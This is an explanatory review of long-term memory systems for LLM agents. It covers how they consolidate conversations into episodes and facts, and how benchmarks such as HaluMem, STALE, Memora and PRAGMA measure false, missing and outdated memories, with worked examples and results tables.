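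1. The software embeds each exchange, meaning a user's message and the agent's reply, and saves it word for word with its date.
2. It finds the most similar existing episode. If the similarity is at least 0.7, a language model decides whether the two concern the same matter and, if so, rewrites the episode to include the new exchange.
3. If there is no merge, the software searches the saved exchanges and keeps those with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the new one.
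4. If at least five remain, the model reads them with the new exchange in date order and writes one or more episodes, each a paragraph of three to six sentences.
5. The model then reads each new episode beside the original exchanges and any related facts already in the semantic store. It writes up to about ten facts, giving priority to details that the episode left out.

The original exchanges stay in the store throughout. Dai and colleagues call this store "subconscious memory", though it is an ordinary raw-history store.

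In an invented example, a user writes on 9 September, "My knee hurt again after Sunday's run." The software has no episode about running yet, so it searches the earlier exchanges.

| Date | Earlier exchange | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | She enters a half marathon on 11 October | 0.74 |
| 17 June | She runs 10 km for the first time | 0.78 |
| 2 July | She buys new running shoes | 0.72 |
| 20 July | Her knee hurts after a hilly run | 0.86 |
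| 11 August | Her physiotherapist, Dr Osei, suggests shorter runs | 0.81 |
| 15 August | She mentions that aspirin gives her hives | 0.38 |

Five earlier exchanges reach 0.7, so the model reads six, including the new one. It might write an episode about a runner whose knee began to hurt while she trained for an autumn race. The episode omits the race date and the physiotherapist's name, which step 5 should recover as separate facts. Step 2 has no minimum count, so it can add her next message about running directly to the episode.

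(The published formula counts only earlier exchanges, so consolidation starts with the sixth on a subject. A worked example in the paper's appendix also counts the new one, which would make it the fifth.)

The aspirin remark stays only in the raw store. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook rare but critical information, such as a safety instruction the user gives once. The agent can still find the remark by searching, but if the user asks what to take for her knee, the exchanges about running may well rank above it.

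### RecMem's cost and accuracy

On LoCoMo with GPT-4.1-mini, RecMem used 193,200 tokens to build the memory of one conversation and Mem0 used 1,520,800, which gives the headline saving of 87%. The saving was 52% against MemoryOS, which has short-, medium- and long-term stores and uses fewer tokens than Mem0. RecMem's total is still about twelve times the length of an average LoCoMo conversation, because the model rereads exchanges and the instructions are long.

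RecMem answered 81.10% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.83% for A-Mem, the best of the three rival memory systems. On LongMemEval-S with the same model, RecMem scored 76.80% and MemoryOS 74.4%, and RecMem's saving over Mem0 was 77.5%. These results show that an agent can skip most of the usual calls and still answer well. They can't show that waiting for repetition improved the answers, because the systems also differ in their prompts and in what they search.

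The count of 5 may suit LoCoMo in particular, since Dai and colleagues used 0.6 and 4 for LongMemEval-S. They describe accuracy as stable around the recommended settings, but raising the count to 6 on LoCoMo lowered accuracy by two points, to 78.9%, which is a fairly large loss for one step.

They also tested the system with one part removed at a time, again using LoCoMo and GPT-4.1-mini. The last column gives each difference as a number of questions out of 1,540.

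| Version | Correct answers | Change from full system |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.10% | |
| Without episodes | 79.94% | −18 |
| Without facts | 70.58% | −162 |
| Without raw exchanges | 51.88% | −450 |
| Without episodes, which also did not guide the extraction of facts | 74.22% | −106 |

Removing the episodes from the records searched to answer questions made almost no difference, and the small loss could come from giving the model fewer records. But the model had still used the episodes to extract the facts. When Dai and colleagues had it extract facts from the raw exchanges alone, accuracy fell from 79.94% to 74.22%. The episodes therefore seem more useful as a draft that shows the model what it has left out than as records to search when a user asks a question. The two versions also used different extraction instructions, which may explain part of the gap.

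This result only weakly supports keeping separate searchable stores of event summaries and facts. An agent could write the summaries, use them to extract facts, and then leave them out of the search, losing about one point. The raw exchanges are also records of events, closer to Tulving's dated episodes than the summaries are, and removing them did by far the most damage. The result therefore does not show that an agent can do without records of events. Much of that damage was inevitable, though, because anything that never recurred was stored only in the raw exchanges.

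More than half of LoCoMo's questions ask for a single fact, which favours a store of facts. Episodes might be more useful for questions about how a situation developed. The study also lacks a version with only the raw exchanges, so it is unclear how much the two kinds of consolidated record together add.

### Rewriting the same memory many times

Step 2 of RecMem rewrites an episode whenever a related exchange arrives. Repeated rewriting can lead to what *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls "summarization drift", in which each rewrite drops a few uncommon details until only a generic account is left.

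Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured how repeated consolidation affects agents that solve tasks. The agents stored lessons about solving problems, so the results apply only indirectly to facts about a user. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 solved 19 visual puzzles without memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, updating them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it consolidated all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were correct in both cases, so the damage came from how the model kept updating the lessons.

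To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do at each update, using a related set of puzzles.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
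| Keep the raw records without consolidating | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but their figures suggest that showing the model its earlier lessons is at least as damaging. Banning rewriting and deletion gained 6.8 points, and then hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20. An early mistake can apparently distort later lessons even when the old text stays unchanged, because the model reads the mistake and builds on it.

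Facts such as a user's home town need much less generalisation than a puzzle, so they may survive better. But a summary of someone's habits or personality is also a generalisation and could go wrong in the same way.

### How a guess becomes a fact

The model can drop a user's doubt when it writes a record, as with Priya's possible allergy. Suppose the runner asked in July whether her new shoes had made her knee sore, and the model stored "The user's new shoes cause knee pain". When she asks for advice in August, the agent retrieves the record, tells her the shoes are causing the pain, and then adds that reply to its memory.

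In RecMem, an exchange includes the agent's reply, so the agent's own repetitions can help a subject reach the count of five. The count measures how often a subject comes up, not how many independent remarks support a claim. Five exchanges about shoes and knees might contain one guess by the user and four repetitions of it by the agent. RecMem instructs the model not to speculate beyond the text, but this does not exclude the agent's repetitions, because they are part of the text.

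Some designs make a stored guess harder to remove. *Use and Disuse* (2026) gives a consolidation prompt in which knowledge the model has already extracted "is not judged again". The model must carry it forward with every identifying detail, although a later statement may revise it. This rule keeps details from drifting. But the original test was whether the information was worth keeping, so a false statement can pass it and stay in memory until something contradicts it.

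An agent that acts on a mistaken belief may never see evidence against it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes an agent that wrongly concludes that a software call always fails, stops making the call, and so never sees it succeed. Similarly, an agent that has recorded that the runner dislikes company would stop suggesting running clubs, and she might have no reason to correct the record.

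### Links back to the conversation

A provenance link points from a record to the turns it came from. Software can use the link to reopen the July message and determine that the claim about shoes began as a question. It can also count how many supporting turns came from the user, and find the records to recheck if she withdraws a remark. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* recommends ranking a user's statements above an agent's inferences, and describes systems that must cite particular episodes for each generalisation. Li and colleagues attach source turns to every record and add new records without overwriting old ones.

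The link helps only if the software or a person follows it. Even then, the cited turns may be real but unrepresentative, as when a user complains three times about running during one bad week.

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AI YOU Town*, combine links with automatic checks. Their system builds a "digital twin", a chatbot that imitates a particular user, and its memory has three layers:

- Working memory holds up to 20 recent turns. Every ten turns, a model compresses the oldest block and the software removes it from this layer.
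- Episodic memory holds the resulting summaries of events, participants and emotions, each with a link to the original dialogue.
- Semantic memory holds patterns that a model infers from recent summaries. The system treats each pattern as a candidate and accepts it only with enough evidence.

Periodically, the system compares the summaries with the archived dialogue and corrects those that don't match. This should catch a summary that turned the runner's question into a statement, if the model detects the difference. A pattern in semantic memory is harder to check because the model infers it from summaries, and any error in them can carry over.

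Lin and colleagues also limit how far one uncertain remark can change a personality score. Each observation has a confidence between 0 and 1, and its variance is 1 minus that confidence, with a small minimum. The new score is a weighted average:

new score = (old score / old variance + observation / its variance) / (1 / old variance + 1 / its variance)

Suppose the runner's extraversion score is 0.5 with a variance of 0.2, and a remark suggests 0.9. The new score is 0.82 if the confidence is 0.95, but only 0.59 if it is 0.3. The formula treats every observation as independent, so if the model drew the same conclusion from the same remark ten times at 0.3 confidence, the score would reach 0.80, almost as high as after one observation at 0.95. Provenance links could prevent this if the software used them to count each remark once, but the paper does not describe such a step.

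The published experiments do not show whether the links and repairs work. Lin and colleagues tested the memory on 300 LoCoMo questions by removing whole layers. The average scores below are out of 1.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3.6-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.628 | 0.641 | 0.563 |
| Without semantic memory | 0.625 | 0.631 | 0.545 |
| Without episodic memory | 0.630 | 0.618 | 0.532 |
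| Without any memory | 0.417 | 0.429 | 0.381 |
| Simple prompt | 0.629 | 0.635 | 0.553 |

The simple prompt scored far above the version without memory, so it must have included retrieved text. It scored about as well as the full system, which suggests that retrieval produced nearly all the benefit and the layers added little.

Without semantic memory, these models scored at most two points lower, compared with more than ten in RecMem. One likely reason is that RecMem extracts its facts from the original exchanges, whereas AI YOU derives its patterns from summaries that have already lost detail. The test sets and models also differ, so this is only a possible explanation.

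Lin and colleagues do not report how many summaries failed the consistency checks, or how often a repair made a summary more accurate. They could have measured this by planting errors in some summaries and counting how many the system corrected. Counting the correct summaries that the system made worse would also be useful, since each repair rewrites the summary again.

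## False, missing and outdated memories

One way to test a memory system is to plant false statements in a conversation and count how many the system stores. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated users in *HaluMem*. After each session, they checked which facts the system had stored, whether it had updated older ones, and how it answered questions.

In one of their examples, the assistant congratulates a user and recalls that friends called Linda and Mark gave support. The user thanks it and names the friends as Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark's name. If the user later asks for help with thank-you cards, an agent that follows the record exactly will address one to Mark instead of Joseph. A test that scores only the final answer would count the error without showing that it began when the memory was extracted.

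### Twenty simulated users

Chen and colleagues invented 20 users and specified each one's job, relationships, health and tastes. They wrote events that changed these details over 10 to 20 years, then turned the events into conversations with an assistant. For each session, they listed the "memory points", the facts that a memory system should record.

The medium version has 30,073 rounds of dialogue, with about 160,000 tokens per user. It includes 14,948 memory points, 3,122 of which update earlier ones, and 3,467 questions. The long version has the same memory points and questions but adds unrelated exchanges, such as maths problems, until each user's history reaches about a million tokens.

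The conversations also contain 2,648 distractors, which are false but plausible statements about the user that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. A good memory system should not store them.

Many of the questions also test whether the agent makes things up: 828 are about things the user never mentioned, and another 769 contain a false premise that the agent should correct. Together they make up 46% of the set, whereas unanswerable questions make up 6% of LongMemEval. Human annotators checked 700 sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct, so roughly one reference item in 23 may be wrong.

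### How HaluMem scores each stage

For extraction, a language model compares the stored records with the memory points and the conversation. The main measures are:

recall = memory points stored correctly / memory points that should be stored

accuracy = total score of all stored records / number of stored records

target precision = total score of records on listed subjects / number of those records

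F1 = 2 × recall × target precision / (recall + target precision)

false-memory resistance = distractors not stored / all distractors

A record scores 1 if the conversation or the reference list supports all of it, 0.5 if it supports part of it, and 0 if it supports none. "Listed subjects" are those that the reference list covers for that session. Mem0, for example, had a recall of 42.91% and a target precision of 86.26%:

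F1 = 2 × 0.4291 × 0.8626 / (0.4291 + 0.8626) = 0.5731, or 57.31%

The correct, hallucination and omission rates for updates are the numbers of correct, wrong and missed updates, each divided by the number of updates the system should have made. The rates for answers work the same way, with the total number of questions as the denominator.

GPT-4o wrote the answers from up to 20 retrieved records and also judged the answers. Memobase limits the length of the text instead of the number of records. An answer counts as an omission if it is incomplete, or if it is "I don't know" when the information was available.

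### Results for five memory systems

The table shows the extraction scores on the medium version. Zep has no entries because its software cannot list everything it stored from one session.

| System | Recall | Target precision | F1 | Accuracy | Distractors resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.91% | 86.26% | 57.31% | 60.86% | 56.80% |
| Memobase | 14.55% | 92.24% | 25.13% | 32.29% | 80.78% |
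| MemOS | 74.07% | 86.25% | 79.70% | 59.55% | 44.94% |
| Supermemory | 41.53% | 90.32% | 56.90% | 60.83% | 51.77% |
| Zep | – | – | – | – | – |

A version of Mem0 that links records in a graph had the highest accuracy, at 61.86%. A record that mixes a true detail with an invented one scores half, so an accuracy of about 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the records are false.

The errors are concentrated in records on unlisted subjects. Mem0 stored 16,291 records, and the 10,556 on listed subjects averaged 86.26%. The overall average was 60.86%, so the other 5,735 must have averaged about 14%. The same calculation gives 14% for MemOS, 11% for Supermemory and 4% for Memobase. The judge apparently compared each record only with the current session, so some of the low-scoring records may be true but come from earlier sessions.

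*TRUSTMEM* (2026), which trains a small model to write better records, gives examples of other systems' errors. One agent read a list of sample commands, such as "add new email to contacts", and recorded that the user had done these things on a particular date. Another read that a church's mosaics had not survived, then stored a description of how lively they looked.

The judge is told to accept anything stated in the dialogue, including by the assistant, so a record that copies a distractor could still get a good accuracy score. False-memory resistance is therefore the better measure of whether a system can tell the user's statements from the assistant's planted errors.

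The second table covers updates and answers. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| System | Updates correct | Updates wrong | Updates missed | Answers omitted | Answers correct | Answers wrong | Wrong, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 25.50% | 0.45% | 74.02% | 27.81% | 53.02% | 19.17% | 27% |
| Memobase | 5.20% | 0.55% | 94.25% | 34.71% | 35.33% | 29.97% | 46% |
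| MemOS | 62.11% | 0.42% | 37.48% | 17.59% | 67.23% | 15.17% | 18% |
| Supermemory | 16.37% | 1.15% | 82.47% | 23.69% | 54.07% | 22.24% | 29% |
| Zep | 47.28% | 0.42% | 52.31% | 22.62% | 55.47% | 21.92% | 28% |

Every system except MemOS missed more than half of the updates. Answers were wrong in 15% to 30% of cases and omitted in 18% to 35%. When Mem0 attempted an answer, it was wrong about 27% of the time:

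19.17 / (53.02 + 19.17) = 0.266

This figure is approximate because incomplete answers count as omissions, even though the agent attempted them, and a correct "I don't know" counts as a correct answer.

The second complication also raises the scores of agents that remember very little. An agent that replied "I don't know" to everything should get the 828 questions about unmentioned things right, for a score of about 24%. On the long version, Mem0 stored only 2,433 records and its recall fell to 3.23%, but it still answered 28.11% of the questions correctly. The share of all questions it answered wrongly fell slightly, to 17.29%, because it omitted far more answers. The share of attempted questions it got wrong rose from 27% to 38%.

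Chen and colleagues conclude that hallucinations accumulate during extraction and updating and carry over into answers. The results fit this conclusion, since the systems that stored more of the right facts generally answered better. But the systems also search differently, and the published results are separate totals for each stage, so they do not show how many wrong answers came from a bad record and how many came from a model that failed to use a good one.

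Finding the cause of a single failure requires tracing it back through the system. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) logged every operation in four agents, along with the text it read and wrote. They define the cause as the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have led to the right answer, assuming that every later step then worked. Human annotators identified it in 160 failures. GPT-5.4 searched the logs automatically and, in its best overall result, found the faulty operation in 46% of cases. Feeding the diagnoses into automatic prompt revision still improved the agents' scores by up to 7.6 percentage points.

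### Few wrong updates, many missed ones

The systems' update hallucination rates were below 2% partly because they attempted few updates. The rate is the share of all required updates that a system got wrong, so a system that never updated anything would score zero. Mem0 should have made 3,122 updates. It made about 796 correctly, got about 14 wrong and missed roughly 2,310. Memobase made about 162 correctly and got about 17 wrong. Its published hallucination rate is 0.55%, but nearly 10% of the updates it attempted were wrong.

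A missed update can also leave a false record behind. If a user moves from Leeds to York and the store still lists Leeds as home, HaluMem counts this as an omission. It also counts an omission if the store never had an address, which is much less harmful because the agent has nothing false to repeat. The published rates combine the two cases. The second case may be common, since Chen and colleagues attribute most missed updates to poor extraction, which leaves the system with no stored fact to revise.

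If an agent adds the new address without retiring the old one, the model may still use the old one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, replaced one irrelevant statement in a prompt with an outdated one, and the accuracy of a small Qwen2.5 model fell from 100% to 44.6%. Deleting the old address would prevent this error, but the agent could no longer say where the user used to live. *PACMI* (2026) therefore recommends keeping outdated records for questions about the past and tracking which other records depend on them. For example, a move to York may also make a record of the user's commute in Leeds obsolete.

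### Storing more lets in more errors

MemOS found the most memory points but also stored the most false statements, 55% of them. It stored 71,793 records in total, nearly five for every memory point. Memobase stored only 19% of the false statements but missed about 85% of the memory points. The pattern was the same in the long version, where MemOS's recall rose to 81.90% while the share of false statements it rejected fell to 28.85%. Mem0's rejection rate rose to 87.65%, but it stored almost nothing.

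This trade-off arises because a distractor, like a real fact, is a specific, plausible statement about the user, which is what extraction prompts are designed to find. A system that stores every such statement will have high recall and low resistance, while one that stores nothing has perfect resistance.

Of two later systems, one stored too much and the other too little. In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted a selective memory with little noise, so they trained a model with 4 billion parameters to decide whether to store a statement, look up earlier records first, wait for more detail, or ignore it. The model's recall on HaluMem was 96.57%, but its resistance was only 19.18%, so it stored about 2,140 of the 2,648 distractors. (Their results table marks lower resistance as better, which reverses the original definition.) *TRUSTMEM* reports results for the other system, AtomMem,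 which had a recall of 0.28%, though the few records it stored were 87.50% accurate. AtomMem answered only 5.56% of questions wrongly, because it omitted 64%.

| System | Recall | Distractors resisted | Updates correct | Answers correct | Answers wrong | Answers omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.07% | 44.94% | 62.11% | 67.23% | 15.17% | 17.59% |
| MemReader-4B | 96.57% | 19.18% | 94.55% | 56.99% | 28.67% | 14.34% |
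| AtomMem | 0.28% | – | 2.14% | 31.27% | 5.56% | 64.00% |
| MOSAIC | 83.94% | 69.68% | 55.77% | 73.10% | 10.17% | 16.74% |

The distractors MemReader stored do not appear to explain its high rate of wrong answers. Kang and colleagues tested three versions. One resisted 33.84% of the distractors and the other two resisted under 20%, yet the share of wrong answers was between 28.4% and 28.7% for all three. GPT-4.1-mini wrote and judged the answers in these tests, whereas GPT-4o had done so for MemOS, which may explain much of the difference between the two systems' rates. Still, the results show that nearly perfect recall and updating are not enough to prevent wrong answers.

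*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a system that had higher recall and resistance than MemOS, so better software can ease the trade-off. Before storing a fact, MOSAIC retrieves the most similar existing records and has a language model check for contradictions. It can then update the old record, reject the new fact, or flag both for a person to review. It also rates how directly someone stated the fact, and does not store facts below a set confidence. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3.5-Plus, a 2026 model, so part of the improvement may come from the model.

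They also planted 50 errors in medical guidelines on high blood pressure, for example by changing a target of under 130/80 to under 160/100. MOSAIC detected 33 of them, and the best of six other systems, all running on GPT-4o, detected 7. The test did not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged every sentence would have scored 100%.

Catching contradictions is harder in conversation than in guidelines, because a contradiction often means the user's life has changed. A system that rejects the newer statement would then keep the outdated one. MOSAIC got 2.85% of HaluMem's updates wrong, or about 5% of those it attempted, and made fewer correct updates than MemOS.

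Another option is to store a fact only if the user stated or confirmed it. This should exclude most distractors, since the user never confirms them. But the agent would also forget useful things it wrote itself, such as a recipe, and the rule would not help when the user was unsure. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that a hedged remark could be stored as a settled fact, which then led all five models tested to make confident wrong decisions. The models responded to how confidently a record was phrased, not to its source, and ignored a simple warning label. The paper recommends keeping the user's degree of certainty in the record, though some models still missed the hedge.

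### How independent are the scores?

Six of the nine people who wrote *HaluMem* work for MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS, and MemOS had the best scores for recall, updates and answers. This doesn't mean that the test is biased, since the code and data are public and the paper reports that MemOS handled distractors poorly. But people who build both a product and a test may bring the same assumptions about which facts are worth storing to both. Most of the MemReader team also works for MemTensor.

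Another weakness is that GPT-4o helped to create the user profiles, wrote the answers and marked them, so its marking may have favoured its own phrasing. Human reviewers checked the memory points and questions, but not GPT-4o's marking.

Later studies mostly reprint the original scores beside results from newer systems, so they do not check those scores independently. Some of the comparisons are misleading. *NLPG* (2026) lists target precision as "Memory Accuracy", which makes Memobase appear 92.24% accurate when its accuracy was 32.29%. *TRUSTMEM* reports an F1 of 69.45% and describes this as 12 points above the strongest earlier system, but its table leaves out MemOS, which scored 79.70%. The rates of correct, wrong and omitted answers in *TRUSTMEM* add up to 74%, so its low rate of wrong answers, 6.07%, is hard to interpret.

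MOSAIC's results on the long version also need careful reading, because they combine two separate runs. Zhao and colleagues report a recall of 90.66%, but only 4,163 of the stored records were about listed subjects. Each of those records would have to cover about three memory points for both numbers to be right.

HaluMem's questions come soon after the relevant session, so it does not measure whether a system retains a fact through months of further updates. *Route to Remember* (2026) tests this by repeating each question 20, 40, 60 and 80 sessions later.

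### Changes the user never announces

People often reveal a change without correcting what they said before. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The two messages do not contradict each other, but an agent should not suggest cycling to work that week.

Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such scenarios and asked three questions about each. The first is whether the old fact still holds, the second assumes that it does, and the third is a request for help that depends on the change without mentioning it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the conversations directly, did best of the existing systems, with 55.2% correct. Among the memory systems, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, LightMem scored 17.8%, Mem0 8.3% and Zep 6.0%. GPT-4o-mini reading a shortened history scored 8.7%.

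Questions that assumed the old fact were the hardest. Mem0 resisted the false assumption in at most 1% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 30% of the simpler scenarios and 14% of the harder ones. But some of these scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, which is supposed to show that the user has moved. The user could be on holiday, so a careful agent would ask before changing the address.

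When a new fact arrived, LightMem's search returned the old one among the top three results in 60.5% of cases. But the system flagged only 3.3% of those old records as needing an update, so old and new facts stayed in the store together.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that makes this decision explicitly. For each new fact, a language model searches for old records that the fact might affect, including ones on other subjects, and keeps, replaces or retires each one. If an old fact no longer holds but the new one is unclear, the system marks the current state as unknown. CUPMem scored 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini. It did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at resisting false assumptions, but worse at applying a change when the question did not hint at it. Chao and colleagues also designed the test, so results on other data would be more convincing.

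### Memora and the cost of outdated memories

An answer can contain every correct fact and still include an outdated one. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) deduct points for outdated facts, which most tests ignore. Their test set, Memora, simulates ten people over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,991 sessions and 1,171 changes to memory, of which 37% are updates or deletions.

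Each question has a list of facts that the reply should include and a list of invalid facts that it should leave out. Uddin and colleagues combine them in a score called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, or FAMA:

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ × (1 − FAA))

λ = number of facts to leave out / total number of facts on both lists

MPA is the share of required facts that the reply includes, and FAA is the share of invalid facts that it leaves out. Suppose a reply should include three facts and leave out two. If it includes all three but also one of the invalid ones, MPA is 1, FAA is 0.5 and λ is 2/5, so FAMA is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The deduction is the number of invalid facts used divided by the total number of required and invalid facts. It is fairly mild, since a reply with all three required facts and both invalid ones would still score 0.6. FAMA also does not penalise invented facts that are in neither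 group.

Uddin and colleagues tested six memory agents on recalling facts, reasoning over several facts, and making recommendations. All six used GPT-4o-mini to write replies. The table shows the sum of each agent's scores on the three tasks, out of a maximum of 300.

| Agent | One week, before deduction | Deduction | One quarter, before deduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 118.0 | 9.1 | 118.6 | 37.9 |
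| LangMem | 173.0 | 23.0 | 127.4 | 43.4 |
| Mem0 | 119.4 | 10.4 | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Memobase | 154.4 | 23.8 | 93.7 | 31.9 |
| MemoryOS | 155.2 | 20.6 | 99.6 | 25.0 |
| Nemori | 159.4 | 22.8 | 106.8 | 26.3 |

The average deduction rose from 18.2 points over a week to 29.5 over a quarter, while the average score before deduction fell. The agents therefore lost about 12% of their points to outdated facts over a week and 29% over a quarter. A-Mem's score before deduction was almost the same for both periods, even though it used far more invalid facts in the longer one, so the deduction is needed to show the difference.

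Mem0's score fell the least over a quarter, but Mem0 also recalled the fewest valid facts. An agent that remembers little can avoid outdated facts, just as it can avoid HaluMem's distractors.

For language models without a memory system, the deduction instead fell from 32.6 points over a week to 17.8 over a quarter. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to the limited context window, which could not hold the whole quarter, so the models lost many outdated facts along with valid ones.

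The researchers also read 25 failed replies for each task, from the agent that did best at that task. In the recommendation task, 16 of the 25 failures came from an outdated preference. One user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent suggested a historical biography. Missing facts caused 18 of the 25 recall failures and all 25 reasoning failures. In one reasoning failure, the agent had retrieved only some of the user's expenses and replied that spending was within budget instead of calculating what was left.

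## From retrieved memories to the reply

An agent can retrieve the right records and still reply wrongly. *PRAGMA* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a test of personal advice, describes a user who remembers digitising parish marriage books in Belgium for the families of Sicilian miners and asks which databases to use next. The user had actually catalogued letters by miners from Abruzzo. The search returned all three sessions that showed this, but GPT-5-mini accepted the user's version and suggested where to find the digitised books.

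### How a record enters the prompt

Retrieved records reach the model as ordinary text, typically placed between an instruction and the user's question. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) print the prompt they used, which tells the model to answer briefly based on the memories. If these lack the information, the model should "say so, but still try your best based on what's available". Under this instruction, the model has to admit a gap and guess in the same reply. Their prompt for an agent without memory is clearer because it gives the model a sentence to use when it cannot answer.

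A record in the prompt makes the model more likely to generate words that agree with it, but the model can still depart from the record or add details that aren't in it.

When the user who moved from Leeds to York wants a dentist, the model could contradict the record of her move, add a job she never mentioned, or blend two records. For example, if the prompt also gives Dr Hale as her dentist in Leeds, the model might tell her that Dr Hale practises in York.

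*MemGuard* (2026) traces the source of such an error by checking the stored records first and then the retrieved text. If neither explains the error, it attributes the error to the generation step. Its categories of generation error include knowledge from the model's parameters intruding on the answer, invented chains of reasoning, and failure to recognise that a question has no answer.

### Supplying the right evidence

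A plain accuracy score counts these errors together with failed searches and bad records, and so do the answer scores that Chen and colleagues report for HaluMem. Yuan and colleagues separated the causes on the usual 1,540 LoCoMo questions. They combined three ways of storing a conversation with three ways of searching it, and GPT-5-mini answered from five retrieved records each time.

An LLM judge counted a failure as a hallucination if the answer directly contradicted the retrieved records, which happened on 0.4% to 1.4% of questions. On another 3.9% to 8.1%, the search returned at least one relevant record but the answer was wrong in some other way. Failed retrieval was far more common, at 11.4% to 46.3%. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) also found that two memory systems, MemoryBank and A-Mem, scored 21 to 22 points lower with practical retrieval than when they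 received the right records.

Errors in the reply make up a larger share of all errors as the search improves. In the best of Yuan and colleagues' nine combinations, 7.4% of questions failed even though the prompt contained a relevant record, and these failures were about two-fifths of all errors. In the worst combination, the figure was 4.4%, less than a tenth of all errors. The search may have caused some of these failures, because a question that needs three facts counts as a reply failure even if the search found only one of them.

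The low hallucination rate is also a narrow measure, because it doesn't count unsupported additions to otherwise correct answers and the test excluded LoCoMo's adversarial questions.

A cleaner experiment gives the model exactly the evidence it needs. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated workplace chats in which people revise decisions and discuss one project across several groups. The table shows the percentage of questions that three models answered correctly when given the relevant passages.

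| Question | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 99.53 | 96.24 | 98.14 |
| Several linked facts | 97.99 | 37.35 | 88.37 |
| Length of time | 60.00 | 34.00 | 54.33 |
| Updated rules | 98.51 | 96.64 | 99.23 |

When given the right passage, each model almost always reported a single fact correctly. Questions about time remained hard. To work out how long a task took, the model had to ignore premature announcements that the task was finished, pick the correct start and end dates, and subtract one from the other. When questions linked several facts, Llama 4 Scout often refused to answer because the evidence looked fragmented, which is a failure to use memory but not a hallucination.

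(The paper's abstract gives 26% accuracy for linked facts with the right evidence. The results table instead has 26.51% as Gemini 3 Flash's score when it read the full history.)

### Advice based on a user's history

Most memory tests use factual questions, but people often want advice. *PRAGMA* has 400 requests for advice from 100 invented users, each with a history of about 160,000 tokens. Half the requests fit the user's history. The other half contain a mistaken memory of an event or propose something that conflicts with how the user has changed over time.

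GPT-5 judged each reply on alignment (whether it suited the user's history) and grounding (whether it explicitly drew on the relevant evidence). A reply can do well on alignment without doing well on grounding. In one example, an agent recommended sports drinks for hard morning runs and gave a general range for sodium. The advice was reasonable for a runner but overlooked this user's low-salt meal plan.

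Yu and colleagues gave several models either the full text of the relevant sessions or a short summary of the evidence in them. These are the grounding scores, out of 100:

| Request | GPT-5-mini, full text | GPT-5-mini, summary | Claude Opus 4.6, full text | Claude Opus 4.6, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on past events | 39 | 97 | 89 | 100 |
| Misremembers an event | 17 | 46 | 70 | 87 |
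| Builds on a gradual change | 17 | 86 | 52 | 100 |
| Conflicts with a gradual change | 25 | 72 | 59 | 83 |

The stronger model used the same evidence much better, and both models did better with summaries. This suggests that models have trouble finding the important details in long sessions, even when all the sessions are relevant. However, the summaries had an unfair advantage because they came from the annotations behind the test, and Yu and colleagues also used summarised evidence to produce the reference answers. The summaries therefore probably contained much of what the judge checked for.

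Oddly, Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower average alignment score with exactly the right sessions (74.00) than with the sessions that an ordinary dense search returned (82.25). The scores must therefore depend on something besides the presence of the evidence, perhaps the extra sessions or the layout of the prompt.

An agent's own summaries can also lose evidence during extraction and search. Yu and colleagues measured how much relevant evidence each system stored, how much of that it retrieved, and how much of the retrieved evidence appeared in the reply. For requests that conflicted with a gradual change, the replies reflected 81.2% of the evidence retrieved from Mem0's short records and 63.3% of the evidence retrieved from A-Mem, which keeps the original text. Yu and colleagues conclude that short records are easier for a model to use.

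Multiplying the three stages together reverses the order:

Mem0: 0.775 × 0.201 × 0.812 = 0.13

A-Mem: 0.991 × 0.489 × 0.633 = 0.31

Roughly 31% of the relevant evidence reached the final reply with A-Mem and 13% with Mem0. A model can mention most of a short list of records more easily than most of a long one, so Mem0's 81.2% may partly reflect how few records it retrieved.

### Deferring to the user's version

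The weaker model, GPT-5-mini, did worst on mistaken memories, like the one about Belgium. Its replies were aligned in only 4% of these cases when it was given the full text of the relevant sessions, and in 12% when it was given a summary. Claude Opus 4.6's replies were aligned in 65% of these cases with either.

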